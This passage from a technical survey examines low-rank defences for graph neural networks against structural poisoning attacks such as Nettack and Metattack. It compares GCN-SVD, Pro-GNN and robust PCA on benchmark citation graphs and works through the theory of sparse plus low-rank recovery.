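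The formula is only a rough guide for real graphs, because their rank is not exactly $r$. In the general case, the expansion of Vu and colleagues has extra terms with $\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2$ in the denominator, where the defender keeps the singular value $\sigma_i$ and drops $\sigma_j$. These terms become large when the cut falls between two similar values. The general case also places a stricter condition on the attack, whose largest singular value must be less than half the gap between $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r+1}$. Six edge changes at one node have a largest singular value of about 2.45, so the gap would have to exceed 4.9, and a spectrum that declines smoothly has no gap that large.

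### The 2020 experiment

Entezari and colleagues tested the defence on Citeseer, Cora-ML and Polblogs with a procedure modelled on that of Zügner and colleagues. They split each graph at random five times, using 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. In each split they chose 40 targets from the test nodes: the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margin (the true class's lead over the best wrong class), the ten correctly classified nodes with the lowest margin, and twenty random nodes. Nettack attacked each target directly and could change both edges and features. Entezari and colleagues then retrained the GCN on the attacked graph, with and without truncation to rank 10.

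The table gives the share of targets that each model classified correctly. It includes t-PINE, a different low-rank method that the same paper tested.

| Model and graph | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GCN, attacked | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| GCN-SVD, clean | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GCN-SVD, attacked | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| t-PINE, clean | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
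| t-PINE, attacked | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.06 instead of 0.09 for the attacked GCN on Polblogs.)

Truncation recovered between two-thirds and three-quarters of the performance lost to Nettack. This is a large effect for such a simple method, and it made GCN-SVD a standard baseline. But the attacker in this experiment did not know about the truncation. Mujkanovic and colleagues later showed that the result does not hold against attackers who do, and GCN-SVD was the weakest of the seven defences they examined.

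The experiment did not include a classifier that ignores the graph, so the recovery is hard to interpret even when the attacker is uninformed. If truncation works partly by emptying the target's row of the adjacency matrix and leaving the GCN with the node's own features, such a classifier might do about as well on Citeseer and Cora-ML. Polblogs has no node features, but it has only two classes, so GCN-SVD's score of 0.62 is only 0.12 above the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

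Ngo and colleagues criticise this way of picking 40 nodes because it can leave out nodes with many edges. Their own benchmark includes the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree. Leaving out high-degree nodes makes the attack look stronger than it is against an undefended GCN. It may also make GCN-SVD look better than it is, since the rank rule implies that GCN-SVD cannot protect these nodes. The experiment tested only Nettack, not a global attack such as Metattack.

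On clean graphs, truncated SVD seems to reduce accuracy modestly, by three to six percentage points. With 200 targets per dataset, a three-point drop is six nodes, which could easily be chance. *GUARD* independently found a significant drop in a GCN's accuracy on clean graphs after SVD preprocessing, which is evidence that the loss is real.

Entezari and colleagues also truncated the feature matrix, but their results provide little evidence about attacks on features. Nettack mostly changes edges, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, and the 2020 paper has no test in which only the features change. In preliminary tests of feature attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues could not make GCN-SVD much more robust than an undefended GCN, even when the attack ignored the defence.

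The other method in the table, *t-PINE* (Al-Sayouri, Papalexakis and colleagues, 2018), was designed to describe each node by a short list of numbers, not to defend against attacks. It stacks the adjacency matrix and a second $n \times n$ matrix, which links each node to the nodes with the most similar features, into a three-dimensional table called a tensor. It then approximates the tensor by a sum of a few simple patterns, much as truncated SVD does for a single matrix. With 32 patterns, Nettack lowered its accuracy by only two points on Citeseer and four on Cora-ML, although it started from a lower accuracy than the GCN. More patterns made it less robust. On Polblogs its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.30, well below random guessing. Entezari and colleagues suggest that this may be because targets in Polblogs have more edges, which gives the attacker a larger budget. Truncating the inputs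 to rank 10 beforehand raised the accuracy to 0.52.

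## How can a low-rank, sparse graph be learned together with the classifier?

GCN-SVD cleans the graph once, before training. The cleaned graph is dense, and neither the known labels nor the similarity of two nodes' features affects which links survive. Pro-GNN, which Jin and colleagues published in the same year, addresses these points by learning the graph, starting from the poisoned matrix $A'$ and adjusting its entries while training the GNN.

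### The objective

Pro-GNN looks for a matrix $S$ and GNN weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\|A'-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta,S,X,y_L)+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat L X),$$

where $S$ must be symmetric with entries between 0 and 1, and $y_L$ holds the known labels. The defender chooses the four weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

The first term keeps $S$ close to the received graph, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed can change only a small part of it. The $\ell_1$ norm pushes $S$ towards being sparse, and the nuclear norm pushes it towards being low-rank. The fourth term is the GNN's classification error on the labelled nodes, so a link that makes those nodes harder to classify tends to lose weight.

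The last term measures feature smoothness. Here $\hat L = D^{-1/2}(D-S)D^{-1/2}$ is the normalised Laplacian of the learned graph, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its degrees $d_i$. Written out, the term is

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat L X)=\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$. A strong link between two nodes with very different features makes this sum large. The term has nothing to do with rank. It rests on a separate observation, that attackers tend to connect dissimilar nodes.

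The first three terms come from statistics. In *Estimation of Simultaneously Sparse and Low Rank Matrices*, Richard, Savalle and Vayatis (2012) wanted to recover matrices made of a few dense blocks, such as the adjacency matrix of a network of friendship groups. A nuclear-norm penalty alone generally gives a matrix with few zeros, and an $\ell_1$ penalty alone treats each entry separately and misses the blocks, so they used the sum of the two.

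One of their tests resembles graph purification. They took the Facebook friendships at one university, kept the 10% of users with the most friends, flipped a share of the links at random and tried to distinguish true links from false ones. With 20% flipped, the combined penalty scored 0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the nuclear norm alone scored 0.885. With 5% flipped, both scored 0.929. The sparsity penalty added little to the nuclear norm on this graph.

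Richard and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of the recovered matrix, but it assumes that the noise in each entry is independent and averages zero. An attacker who chooses edges deliberately, and mostly inserts them, violates both conditions. The bound therefore does not apply to Pro-GNN, which uses the same penalties to defend against such attacks.

### One pass of the algorithm

The $\ell_1$ and nuclear norms have kinks where an entry or a singular value reaches zero, so plain gradient descent handles them badly. The usual remedy is a proximal operator. For a penalty $R$ and a matrix $Z$, it is

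$$\mathrm{prox}_R(Z)=\arg\min_S\ \tfrac12\|S-Z\|_F^2+R(S),$$

the matrix that best trades closeness to $Z$ against a small penalty. For a single positive number $z$ and the penalty $\alpha|s|$, setting the derivative of $\tfrac12(s-z)^2+\alpha s$ to zero gives $s=z-\alpha$, or $s=0$ if $z$ is smaller than $\alpha$. This operation is called soft-thresholding. Applied to every entry, it is the proximal operator of the $\ell_1$ norm:

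$$\mathrm{prox}_{\alpha\|\cdot\|_1}(Z)=\mathrm{sgn}(Z)\odot(|Z|-\alpha)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The operator for the nuclear norm does the same to the singular values and leaves the singular vectors alone:

$$\mathrm{prox}_{\beta\|\cdot\|_*}(Z)=U\,\mathrm{diag}\big((\sigma_i-\beta)_+\big)V^{\top}.$$

Truncated SVD leaves the leading singular values unchanged, while soft-thresholding reduces every singular value by the same amount, down to a minimum of zero, and lowers the rank by setting the small ones to zero. Jin and colleagues consider this reduction an advantage because Metattack enlarges the singular values.

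The algorithm sets $S=A'$, picks random GNN weights and then repeats the following steps, where $\eta$ is a small step size:

1. Take one gradient step on $S$ to reduce the three smooth parts of the objective, which are the distance to $A'$, the classification error and the feature-smoothness term.
2. Compute the SVD of $S$ and lower every singular value by $\eta\beta$, stopping at zero.
3. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by $\eta\alpha$, stopping at zero.
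4. Average $S$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, then set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1.
5. Hold $S$ fixed and take several ordinary gradient steps on the GNN's weights.

In the first pass, $S$ equals $A'$, so the gradient of the closeness term is zero. Once the other terms have changed $S$, the closeness term pulls each entry back towards its value in $A'$.

The steps partly undo one another. Removing small entries usually raises the rank again, and lowering singular values makes zero entries nonzero, so the final $S$ is only approximately low-rank. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the best $S$. The closeness term and the two norms are convex, but the neural network's error is not, so the process can settle in a local minimum.

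### The two thresholds on the toy graph

The toy graph from the earlier sections, with its self-loops and its false edge between $a$ and $b$, shows what steps 2 and 3 do. Lowering its singular values (5.24, 4.83, 0.83 and 0.76) by 1 reduces the first two to 4.24 and 3.83 and sets the others to zero. Lowering the entries of the resulting matrix by 0.35 then gives the last column of this table.

| Pair of nodes | Received weight | After lowering singular values by 1 | After lowering entries by 0.35 |
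|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ (the false edge) | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| $a$ or $b$ with a member of its own group | 1 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Other pairs inside a group | 1 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| $a$ or $b$ with the other members of the opposite group | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Other pairs across the groups | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |

Unlike truncation alone, the combination separates the two groups completely, because the second threshold deletes the false edge and the new links around it. This threshold also raises the rank from 2 back to 4, although the two extra singular values are only about 0.03.

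The example favours the method more than real data would. Pro-GNN works on a matrix without self-loops, where every eigenvalue is lower by 1. The two large eigenvalues fall to 4.24 and 3.83, while the eigenvalue of −0.83, which accounts for much of the false edge, becomes −1.83. Lowering the singular values by 1 leaves the false edge at 0.59 and the true edges between 0.58 and 0.68, so no threshold on the entries can separate them. The defender would have to lower the singular values by about 1.83, which would leave the false edge at 0.19 and the true edges at 0.43 or more.

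The thresholds must also be converted into weights in the objective. If the objective had only the closeness term and one of the two norms, the best $S$ would come from a single soft-thresholding, by $\beta/2$ for the singular values or $\alpha/2$ for the entries. Lowering the singular values by 1 therefore corresponds to $\beta=2$, well inside the range of 0 to 5 that Jin and colleagues explored on Cora. Lowering the entries by 0.35 corresponds to $\alpha=0.7$, but the largest $\alpha$ they explored was 0.064, which gives a threshold of 0.032. A threshold that small can remove very faint links but not a false edge that still has a weight of 0.31.

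Feature smoothness can also make the graph sparse. If the entries are non-negative and we ignore the division by degrees, the smoothness term is a weighted version of the sum in the $\ell_1$ norm. Together with the closeness term, it lowers the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$ by a further $\lambda\|x_i-x_j\|^2/4$, which acts as a soft threshold that is higher for edges between less similar nodes.

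### Results under Metattack

Jin and colleagues poisoned the four standard graphs with Metattack, changing between 0 and 25% of the edges. They trained on 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 80%. Each figure is an average of ten runs. They used validation results to tune the defences, including the rank for GCN-SVD, which they chose from six values between 5 and 200. The comparison also includes GCN-Jaccard, the filter that deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common. On Cora, the accuracies in per cent were:

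| Edges changed | GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN without feature smoothness | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 58.9 | 65.7 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

Pro-GNN loses almost no accuracy on the clean graph and remains far more accurate than the other methods under heavy attack. GCN-SVD reversed most of the damage from Nettack in its own 2020 experiment. Here it is never more than five points better than an undefended GCN, and at 20% perturbation it is slightly worse. Jin and colleagues attribute this to GCN-SVD being designed for targeted attacks.

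In the learned graphs for both Pubmed and Polblogs, the false edges had much smaller weights than the true ones. This is direct evidence of purification, which accuracy figures alone cannot provide.

The Nettack experiments targeted test nodes with more than ten edges and allowed one to five changes per node. With five changes on Citeseer, Pro-GNN improved on the GCN by 23% and on the other defences by 11%. It also performed best when random edges were added, up to as many as the graph already had. This result fits the suspicion that low-rank methods remove scattered edges of any origin.

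### Comparison with no graph at all

A defender can also discard the graph. If every entry of the adjacency matrix is zero, the GCN's self-loops are all that remain, and it becomes an ordinary neural network that no structural attack can affect. Jin and colleagues ran this baseline beside the poisoned graphs with 25% of the edges changed:

| Dataset | GCN | GCN-SVD | No graph | Pro-GNN without feature smoothness | Pro-GNN |
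|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 52.1 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 57.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | – |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

The baseline beats GCN-SVD on all four datasets, so at this level of attack, truncating the graph is worse than deleting it. On Pubmed, GCN-SVD's accuracy falls only from 83.4% on the clean graph to 82.7% as the attack grows, and it stays just below the baseline's 84.1%. This would be expected if truncation had nearly emptied the rows of the matrix, and on a graph as large as Pubmed the average leverage is only about 0.01 even at rank 200.

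The full Pro-GNN beats the no-graph baseline by 2.7 to 7.6 points on the three datasets where it can run, so even a badly poisoned graph evidently contains useful information. But on Cora, removing the feature smoothness term leaves Pro-GNN 5.6 points below that baseline and eliminates 13 of the 22 points it gains over the GCN.

Low rank still contributes to accuracy. On Cora, the smoothness term alters accuracy by at most about one point when up to 15% of edges are changed. On Citeseer and Pubmed, it adds less than three points even at 25%. Polblogs is the cleanest test of low rank because its nodes have no features. With 10% of its edges changed, a GCN scores 70.7%, GCN-SVD 81.2% and Pro-GNN without smoothness 89.4%. However, Polblogs suits low-rank methods unusually well because it is dense and has just two large communities.

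Even the version without smoothness does not isolate the effect of low rank. It still uses the labels and the sparsity penalty, and it lowers the weights of true edges while the GCN gives each node a self-loop of weight 1. In the toy graph, a node with four neighbours originally provides 20% of its own average, but 36% when its edge weights drop to 0.44. Lowering the edge weights thus moves the GCN partway towards the graph-free classifier, which already does better than a GCN under heavy attack.

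### What each term contributes

Jin and colleagues found more support for low rank in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they do. On Cora and Citeseer, they kept one of the four weights at a time and set the others to zero. The nuclear norm alone did better than any other term alone. Feature smoothness alone also clearly beat an undefended GCN. Sparsity alone helped only under heavy attack, and the classification error alone helped only under light attack.

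On Cora with 10% of the edges changed, tuning the nuclear-norm weight $\beta$ while keeping the other terms improved accuracy by more than 10% over leaving the nuclear norm out. Pro-GNN scores 79.0% in this setting, so without the nuclear norm it would be roughly level with the undefended GCN's 70.4%.

These results are more consistent with the earlier table than they first appear. At 10% of edges changed, the nuclear norm adds about ten points and feature smoothness about one. At 25%, smoothness adds 13 points on Cora. Low rank seems to provide most of the benefit while the communities are still clear in the received graph. Once the attacker has added enough edges between them, the leading components are contaminated too, and the only clean information is in the features, which Metattack leaves unchanged in these experiments. Removing only the nuclear norm at every level of attack would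 test this explanation.

In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that many defences use rules of thumb such as low rank without tying them to the GNN's expected error on new nodes, so it is hard to say why removing a given edge should help. Pro-GNN partly answers this by including the classification error in its objective, but that error covers only the labelled training nodes, and Metattack is designed to spoil training on those nodes.

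A further experiment tested whether learning the graph and the GNN together is worthwhile. In a two-stage version, Jin and colleagues first cleaned the graph without the classification term, then trained a GNN on the result. These are the accuracies on Cora:

| Edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| Joint training | 83.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 |

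Joint training scores nearly ten points higher than the two-stage version on the clean graph, but the gap closes as the attack grows, and at 25% the two-stage version is slightly ahead. So the labels mainly keep the cleaning from damaging a good graph, and don't help it resist a strong attack. The two-stage scores barely change as the attack grows, possibly because the features, which stay the same, largely determine the cleaned graph.

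### Attempts to repeat the results

Later studies have found much smaller gains for Pro-GNN. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) used the same training, validation and test proportions and the same version of Metattack, with a budget of 20% of the edges. *β-GNN* (Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test to compare existing defences with its own, which mixes the predictions of a GNN and a graph-free network. An earlier survey by Jin, Li and colleagues, some of whom also designed Pro-GNN, reports Metattack results too. The accuracies below are for Cora with 20% of the edges changed.

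| Study | GCN | GCN-SVD | No graph | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (Pro-GNN) | 59.6 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 73.3 |
| Jin, Li and colleagues (survey) | 48.7 | 55.9 | – | – |
| *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* | 32.0 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 45.1 |
| Aslan and colleagues | 58.7 | 61.5 | 63.3 | 57.1 |

(The 62.1 comes from the test at 25%, but the number of changed edges makes no difference to a classifier that ignores them.)

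The attack did more damage in the heterophily study than in the original paper. The undefended GCN and Pro-GNN both scored 28 points lower. On Citeseer, Pro-GNN scored 46.6%, below the GCN (49.4%) and the graph-free network (67.7%).

That explanation does not work for the results of Aslan and colleagues, whose GCN scored almost the same as the GCN in the original experiments. The difference there may come from tuning, because they used the settings suggested in DeepRobust, a software library of graph attacks and defences, while the original experiments tuned each model on validation data. Pro-GNN has a lot to tune, including four weights in its objective, two step sizes and the number of GNN steps per pass. Ngo and colleagues list attack-specific settings and fixed data splits among the common sources of bias in this field. They studied only targeted attacks, but the same concern applies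 here.

GCN-SVD, on the other hand, is consistently weak. A graph-free classifier beats it on Cora in all three studies that include one. The same is true of Pro-GNN in the two later studies.

A low-rank graph can still help a different kind of GNN. The heterophily study also ran GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own features separately from the average of its neighbours' features, on the truncated graph. It scored 68.9% on Cora and 69.1% on Citeseer, compared with 64.6% and 67.7% without a graph. GCN-SVD, which mixes a node's features with its neighbours', scored 47.8% and 51.2%. Much of GCN-SVD's poor performance may therefore come from how the GCN uses the truncated graph.

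The results for targeted attacks are similar. When Aslan and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora with five changes per target, Pro-GNN classified 58.6% of the targets correctly, GCN-SVD 60.7%, the undefended GCN 52.8%, and the graph-free network 60.2%.

### The price of repeated decompositions

Pro-GNN needs a new decomposition every time it updates the graph, whereas GCN-SVD needs only one. The computation grows as $n^3$, so an update on Pubmed takes about 500 times as much computation as one on Cora. Memory is also a problem, because any entry of $S$ can be non-zero while the algorithm runs. One dense matrix for Pubmed has 389 million entries and takes up about 1.6 gigabytes in single precision. The SVD adds two more matrices of that size, and training needs further copies for the gradients.

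Aslan and colleagues ran out of memory when running Pro-GNN on Pubmed with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. On Squirrel, a graph of 5,201 Wikipedia pages, training took almost two days. They consider methods with this cubic complexity impractical beyond about 10,000 nodes. Later low-rank defences have tried to avoid the full decomposition. Mujkanovic and colleagues, who designed attacks with knowledge of Pro-GNN, also found that training it required a lot of computation, which they attributed to the nuclear norm. They omitted that term from the copies they trained to build an attack, then restored it for the final test.

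## Can a graph be split into a low-rank part and a sparse set of false edges?

Pro-GNN looks for one cleaned graph that is both low-rank and sparse. Papers use almost the same words for a different idea, in which the received graph is the sum of a low-rank matrix (the clean graph) and a sparse matrix (the attacker's changes). If $L$ is the cleaned graph in both cases, the two ideas minimise

$$\underbrace{\|A'-L\|_F^2+\alpha\|L\|_1+\beta\|L\|_*}_{\text{Pro-GNN, without its other terms}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1,\quad S=A'-L.}_{\text{additive split}}$$

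From here on, $S$ is the matrix of changes and no longer the cleaned graph. It has 1 for each inserted edge and −1 for each deleted one.

Pro-GNN applies the $\ell_1$ norm to the graph, while the additive split applies it to the changes. Pro-GNN penalises changes by squared distance, so removing an entry of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but halving it adds only 0.25. This favours small reductions in many places. Under the $\ell_1$ norm the penalties are 1 and 0.5, so spreading the same total reduction over more entries does not lower the penalty. An attack consists of a few complete changes, so the additive split seems the more natural model.

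### Robust principal component analysis

The additive split is known in statistics as robust principal component analysis. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, illustrate it with surveillance video. If each column of a matrix is one frame, the fixed background is nearly the same in every column and forms the low-rank part, while people walking past change only a few pixels and form the sparse part. To separate the two, they solve the convex programme

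$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=A'.$$

They proved that this recovers both parts exactly under certain conditions. Some conditions are necessary because a matrix with a single non-zero entry is both rank 1 and sparse, so it could belong to either part.

The low-rank part must be spread out. If $L$ has rank $r$, no node's leverage may exceed $\mu r/n$, so $\mu$ is at least the ratio of the highest leverage to the average. There is also a limit on single entries. With the singular vectors of $L$ as the columns of $U$ and $V$, no entry of $UV^{\top}$ may exceed $\sqrt{\mu r}/n$. The non-zero entries of $S$ may have any values, but their positions must be uniformly random. The programme with $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ then succeeds with probability close to 1 if

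$$r\le \frac{\rho_r\, n}{\mu(\log n)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|S\|_0\le\rho_s n^2,$$

where $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are fixed constants.

Attacks on graphs fall well within the limit on the number of changes. An attacker with a 5% budget on Cora alters about 506 of 6.2 million adjacency matrix entries, or 0.008%. The difficulty is the positions of the changes, which an attacker chooses deliberately.

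Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, proved recovery guarantees without assuming randomness. In their simplest result, recovery is exact for a suitable $\lambda$ if the largest number of changes at any node, multiplied by the square root of the highest leverage, is below 1/12. Even if every node has the same leverage, this allows fewer than $\sqrt{n/r}/12$ changes per node. For a rank-7 graph with as many nodes as Cora's largest component, the limit is 1.6, so each node could have at most one change. The programme may still work when this condition is not met.

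### Changes concentrated at one node

Both papers warn against an $S$ whose non-zero entries all lie in a few columns. The toy graph from the earlier sections, with its two fully linked groups of five, shows why. If an attacker cuts node $a$'s four links to its own group and links it to all five nodes of the other, the graph becomes two fully linked groups of four and six. The rank is still 2, and no method that uses only the matrix can tell that $a$ has moved.

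Targeted attacks usually stop well short of this, but they still put all their changes in one row and one column. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' main theorem gives a sharper condition for this case, $\mu(S)\,\xi(L)<1/6$. Here $\mu(S)$, which is unrelated to the $\mu$ above, is the largest possible singular value of a matrix that has non-zero entries only where $S$ does, all with absolute value at most 1. $\xi(L)$ is at most twice the square root of the highest leverage.

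For a star of $k$ edges, $\mu(S)$ is $\sqrt k$. If leverage is perfectly even, the condition therefore holds when

$$n>144\,kr.$$

For a star of six changes at one node of a rank-7 graph, the guarantee requires more than 6,048 nodes. This requirement is less strict than the number of changes suggests, but Cora's largest component, with 2,485 nodes, is still too small to meet it.

### A clean graph that is already sparse

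A more serious problem is that the clean graph is itself sparse, so the programme can put its edges in the sparse part along with the attacker's changes. With the usual $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, the best split has $L=0$ whenever the largest singular value of $A'$ is at most $\sqrt n$.

The proof uses the matrix $Q=\lambda A'$, which has singular values of at most 1 and entries of at most $\lambda$. Write $\langle Q,M\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries of $Q$ and $M$. For any split $A'=L+S$,

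$$\|L\|_*\ge\langle Q,L\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\|S\|_1\ge\langle Q,S\rangle.$$

The first inequality holds because no singular value of $Q$ exceeds 1, and the second because no entry of $Q$ exceeds $\lambda$ in size. Adding them gives

$$\|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\ \ge\ \langle Q,A'\rangle=\lambda\sum_{i,j}(A'_{ij})^2=\lambda\|A'\|_1,$$

where the last step uses the fact that every entry of $A'$ is 0 or 1. The right-hand side is the cost of $L=0$ and $S=A'$, so no split is cheaper. If the largest singular value is strictly below $\sqrt n$, every other split costs more. In the language of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' optimality conditions, $Q$ is a dual certificate.

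An adjacency matrix has no singular value above the graph's highest degree. In a graph of 2,500 nodes where no node has more than 50 edges, the programme can therefore return an empty clean graph and treat every edge, true or false, as a change. The same probably happens on Cora. To avoid it, Cora's component would need a singular value above 49.8, which would take a very dense core. A fully linked group of 51 papers would produce such a value, but it would use 1,275 of the 5,069 edges.

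Applying GCN normalisation to the matrix makes no difference. If the edges have positive weights, the same proof works with $Q$ equal to $\lambda$ times the unweighted adjacency matrix.

This does not contradict Candès and colleagues' theorem, because sparse graphs violate its conditions. For example, a graph made of $n/K$ separate, fully linked groups of $K$ nodes, including self-loops, has even leverage. But the entries of $UV^{\top}$ inside a group are $1/K$, so $\mu$ must be at least $n/K$. The theorem's rank limit then requires $K$ to be at least of order $\sqrt n\log n$.

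The toy graph shows the change from success to failure. The table gives the objective value for three ways to split it, first with its two groups of five and one false edge, then with four more groups of five added.

| Split | Cost with two groups ($n=10$) | Cost with six groups ($n=30$) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in $L$, false edge in $S$ | 10.63 | 30.37 |
| Everything in $S$ | 16.44 | 27.75 |
| Everything in $L$ | 11.66 | 31.66 |

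With two groups, the correct split has the lowest objective value of all possible splits, and the programme recovers the clean graph exactly, which neither truncated SVD nor soft-thresholding of the singular values did. Adding four more groups that have no connection to the attack, for six in total, leaves the largest singular value at 5.24 but raises $\sqrt n$ to 5.48, so the programme puts everything in $S$.

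A defender can choose a larger $\lambda$. Any value between 0.2 and 0.8 separates the false edge from the groups of five, however many groups there are. In general, only values between $1/\sigma_1(A')$ and 1 are worth trying. Below that range $L$ is zero, and above it $S$ is zero, because $\|S\|_1$ is never smaller than $\|S\|_*$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest solving the programme for many values and looking for a range where the solution stays the same.

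Tuning $\lambda$ does not help with realistic communities, however, because most of their members have no direct link. Suppose a share $p$ of the entries in a community's $K\times K$ block are 1, and the defender puts a constant weight $t$ between 0 and 1 on the whole block in $L$. The remainder in $S$ then has $\ell_1$ norm

$$K^2\big[p(1-t)+(1-p)t\big]=K^2\big[p+(1-2p)t\big].$$

If $p$ is below one half, this grows with $t$, so moving the community into $L$ increases both terms of the objective, whatever $\lambda$ is. If Cora's seven topics were equal in size and every citation stayed within its topic, $p$ would be only about 1%.

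Allowing for noise does not solve this either. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) adds a third part for small errors in every entry, and proves that the error in the recovered low-rank matrix is at most proportional to the noise level. But a true edge that fits no broad pattern is too large to count as a small error, because it differs from the low-rank part by about 1, as much as a false edge does.

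### Guarantees for planted communities

The additive split has guarantees on graphs when the goal is to find communities. Oymak and Hassibi (2011), in *Finding Dense Clusters via "Low Rank + Sparse" Decomposition*, treated a dense cluster as a fully linked group with a few edges missing, and showed that the split finds such clusters if they are large enough. Chen, Jalali and colleagues (2011), in *Clustering Partially Observed Graphs via Convex Optimization*, looked for the clustering with the fewest disagreements, which are edges missing within clusters or present between them. The clustering is the low-rank part and the disagreements are the sparse part.

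Chen, Sanghavi and Xu (2012), in *Improved Graph Clustering*, extended this to much sparser graphs. In the basic version of their model, two nodes in the same cluster share an edge with probability $p$, and two nodes in different clusters with a lower probability $q$. The unknown matrix $Y$ has 1 for each pair in the same cluster and 0 elsewhere. Their programme relaxes this to entries between 0 and 1 and maximises

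$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1-t}{t}}\sum_{A'_{ij}=1}Y_{ij}\;-\;\sqrt{\tfrac{t}{1-t}}\sum_{A'_{ij}=0}Y_{ij}\;-\;48\sqrt n\,\|Y\|_*,$$

where $t$ is a number between $q$ and $p$, and every node has a self-loop.

The two weights lower the one-half threshold for filling in a community. With $t=0.01$, a present edge counts 99 times as much as an absent one, so the first two terms favour filling in a community once more than 1% of its pairs have edges. Chen and colleagues describe the method as a weighted version of the sparse and low-rank split.

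Their theorem guarantees exact recovery with high probability if the smallest cluster has $K$ nodes and

$$\frac{p-q}{\sqrt{p(1-q)}}\ \ge\ c\,\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt n}{K},\ \frac{(\log n)^2}{\sqrt K}\right\}$$

for some constant $c$. The left-hand side is at most 1, so clusters must have at least about $\sqrt n$ nodes, however dense they are. When $q$ is small, $p$ must be at least of order $n/K^2$. In a graph of 2,500 nodes, clusters of 50 would have to be almost fully linked, while clusters of 500 could have a density of around 1%, if the constant and the logarithm are ignored.

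Citation graphs seem too sparse for even this result to apply. Chen and colleagues note that a more careful proof would replace $(\log n)^2$ with $\sqrt{\log n}$. Even then, with $c=1$, each node in a graph the size of Cora would need about eight neighbours in its own cluster, but the average node there has only 4.1 neighbours in total. Polblogs, which has two large communities and an average of 27.4 neighbours per node, could meet this condition. This fits the earlier finding that low-rank defences do unusually well on Polblogs.

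A better algorithm may not help much. Chen and colleagues proved that when each cluster contains a fixed share of the nodes, no algorithm, however slow, can improve on their condition by more than logarithmic factors. For smaller clusters, they point to the problem of finding a fully linked group hidden in a random graph. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can solve this problem if the group is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. *Discussion* (2012), a comment on a paper about graphical models, notes that methods based on the nuclear and $\ell_1$ norms can find groups of this size but may be unable to find smaller ones.

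The theorem also allows an adversary who can only add edges inside clusters and remove edges between them. These changes make the communities clearer, although they can mislead some spectral algorithms. Metattack mostly makes the opposite changes. The guarantee covers random false edges between clusters, which raise $q$, but not ones an attacker places deliberately.

### What combining the two norms can gain

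Pro-GNN applies both norms to the same matrix, an approach that has its own theoretical limit. *Simultaneously Structured Models with Application to Sparse and Low-rank Matrices* (Oymak, Jalali and colleagues, 2012) studies how to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. The matrix has rank $r$ and is zero outside a $k\times k$ block. About $rk$ numbers describe it, so a method that used both properties might need only about that many measurements.

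Oymak and colleagues proved that combining the nuclear and $\ell_1$ norms does not achieve this. Any weighted sum of the two needs at least of order

$$\min\{k^2,\ rn\}$$

measurements, which is roughly what the better of the two norms needs alone. For a single fully linked community of 50 nodes in a graph of 2,500, about 100 numbers describe a rank-1 block of that size, but $k^2$ and $rn$ are both 2,500. A search that minimised the actual rank and number of non-zero entries would need far fewer measurements, but it is not computationally practical.

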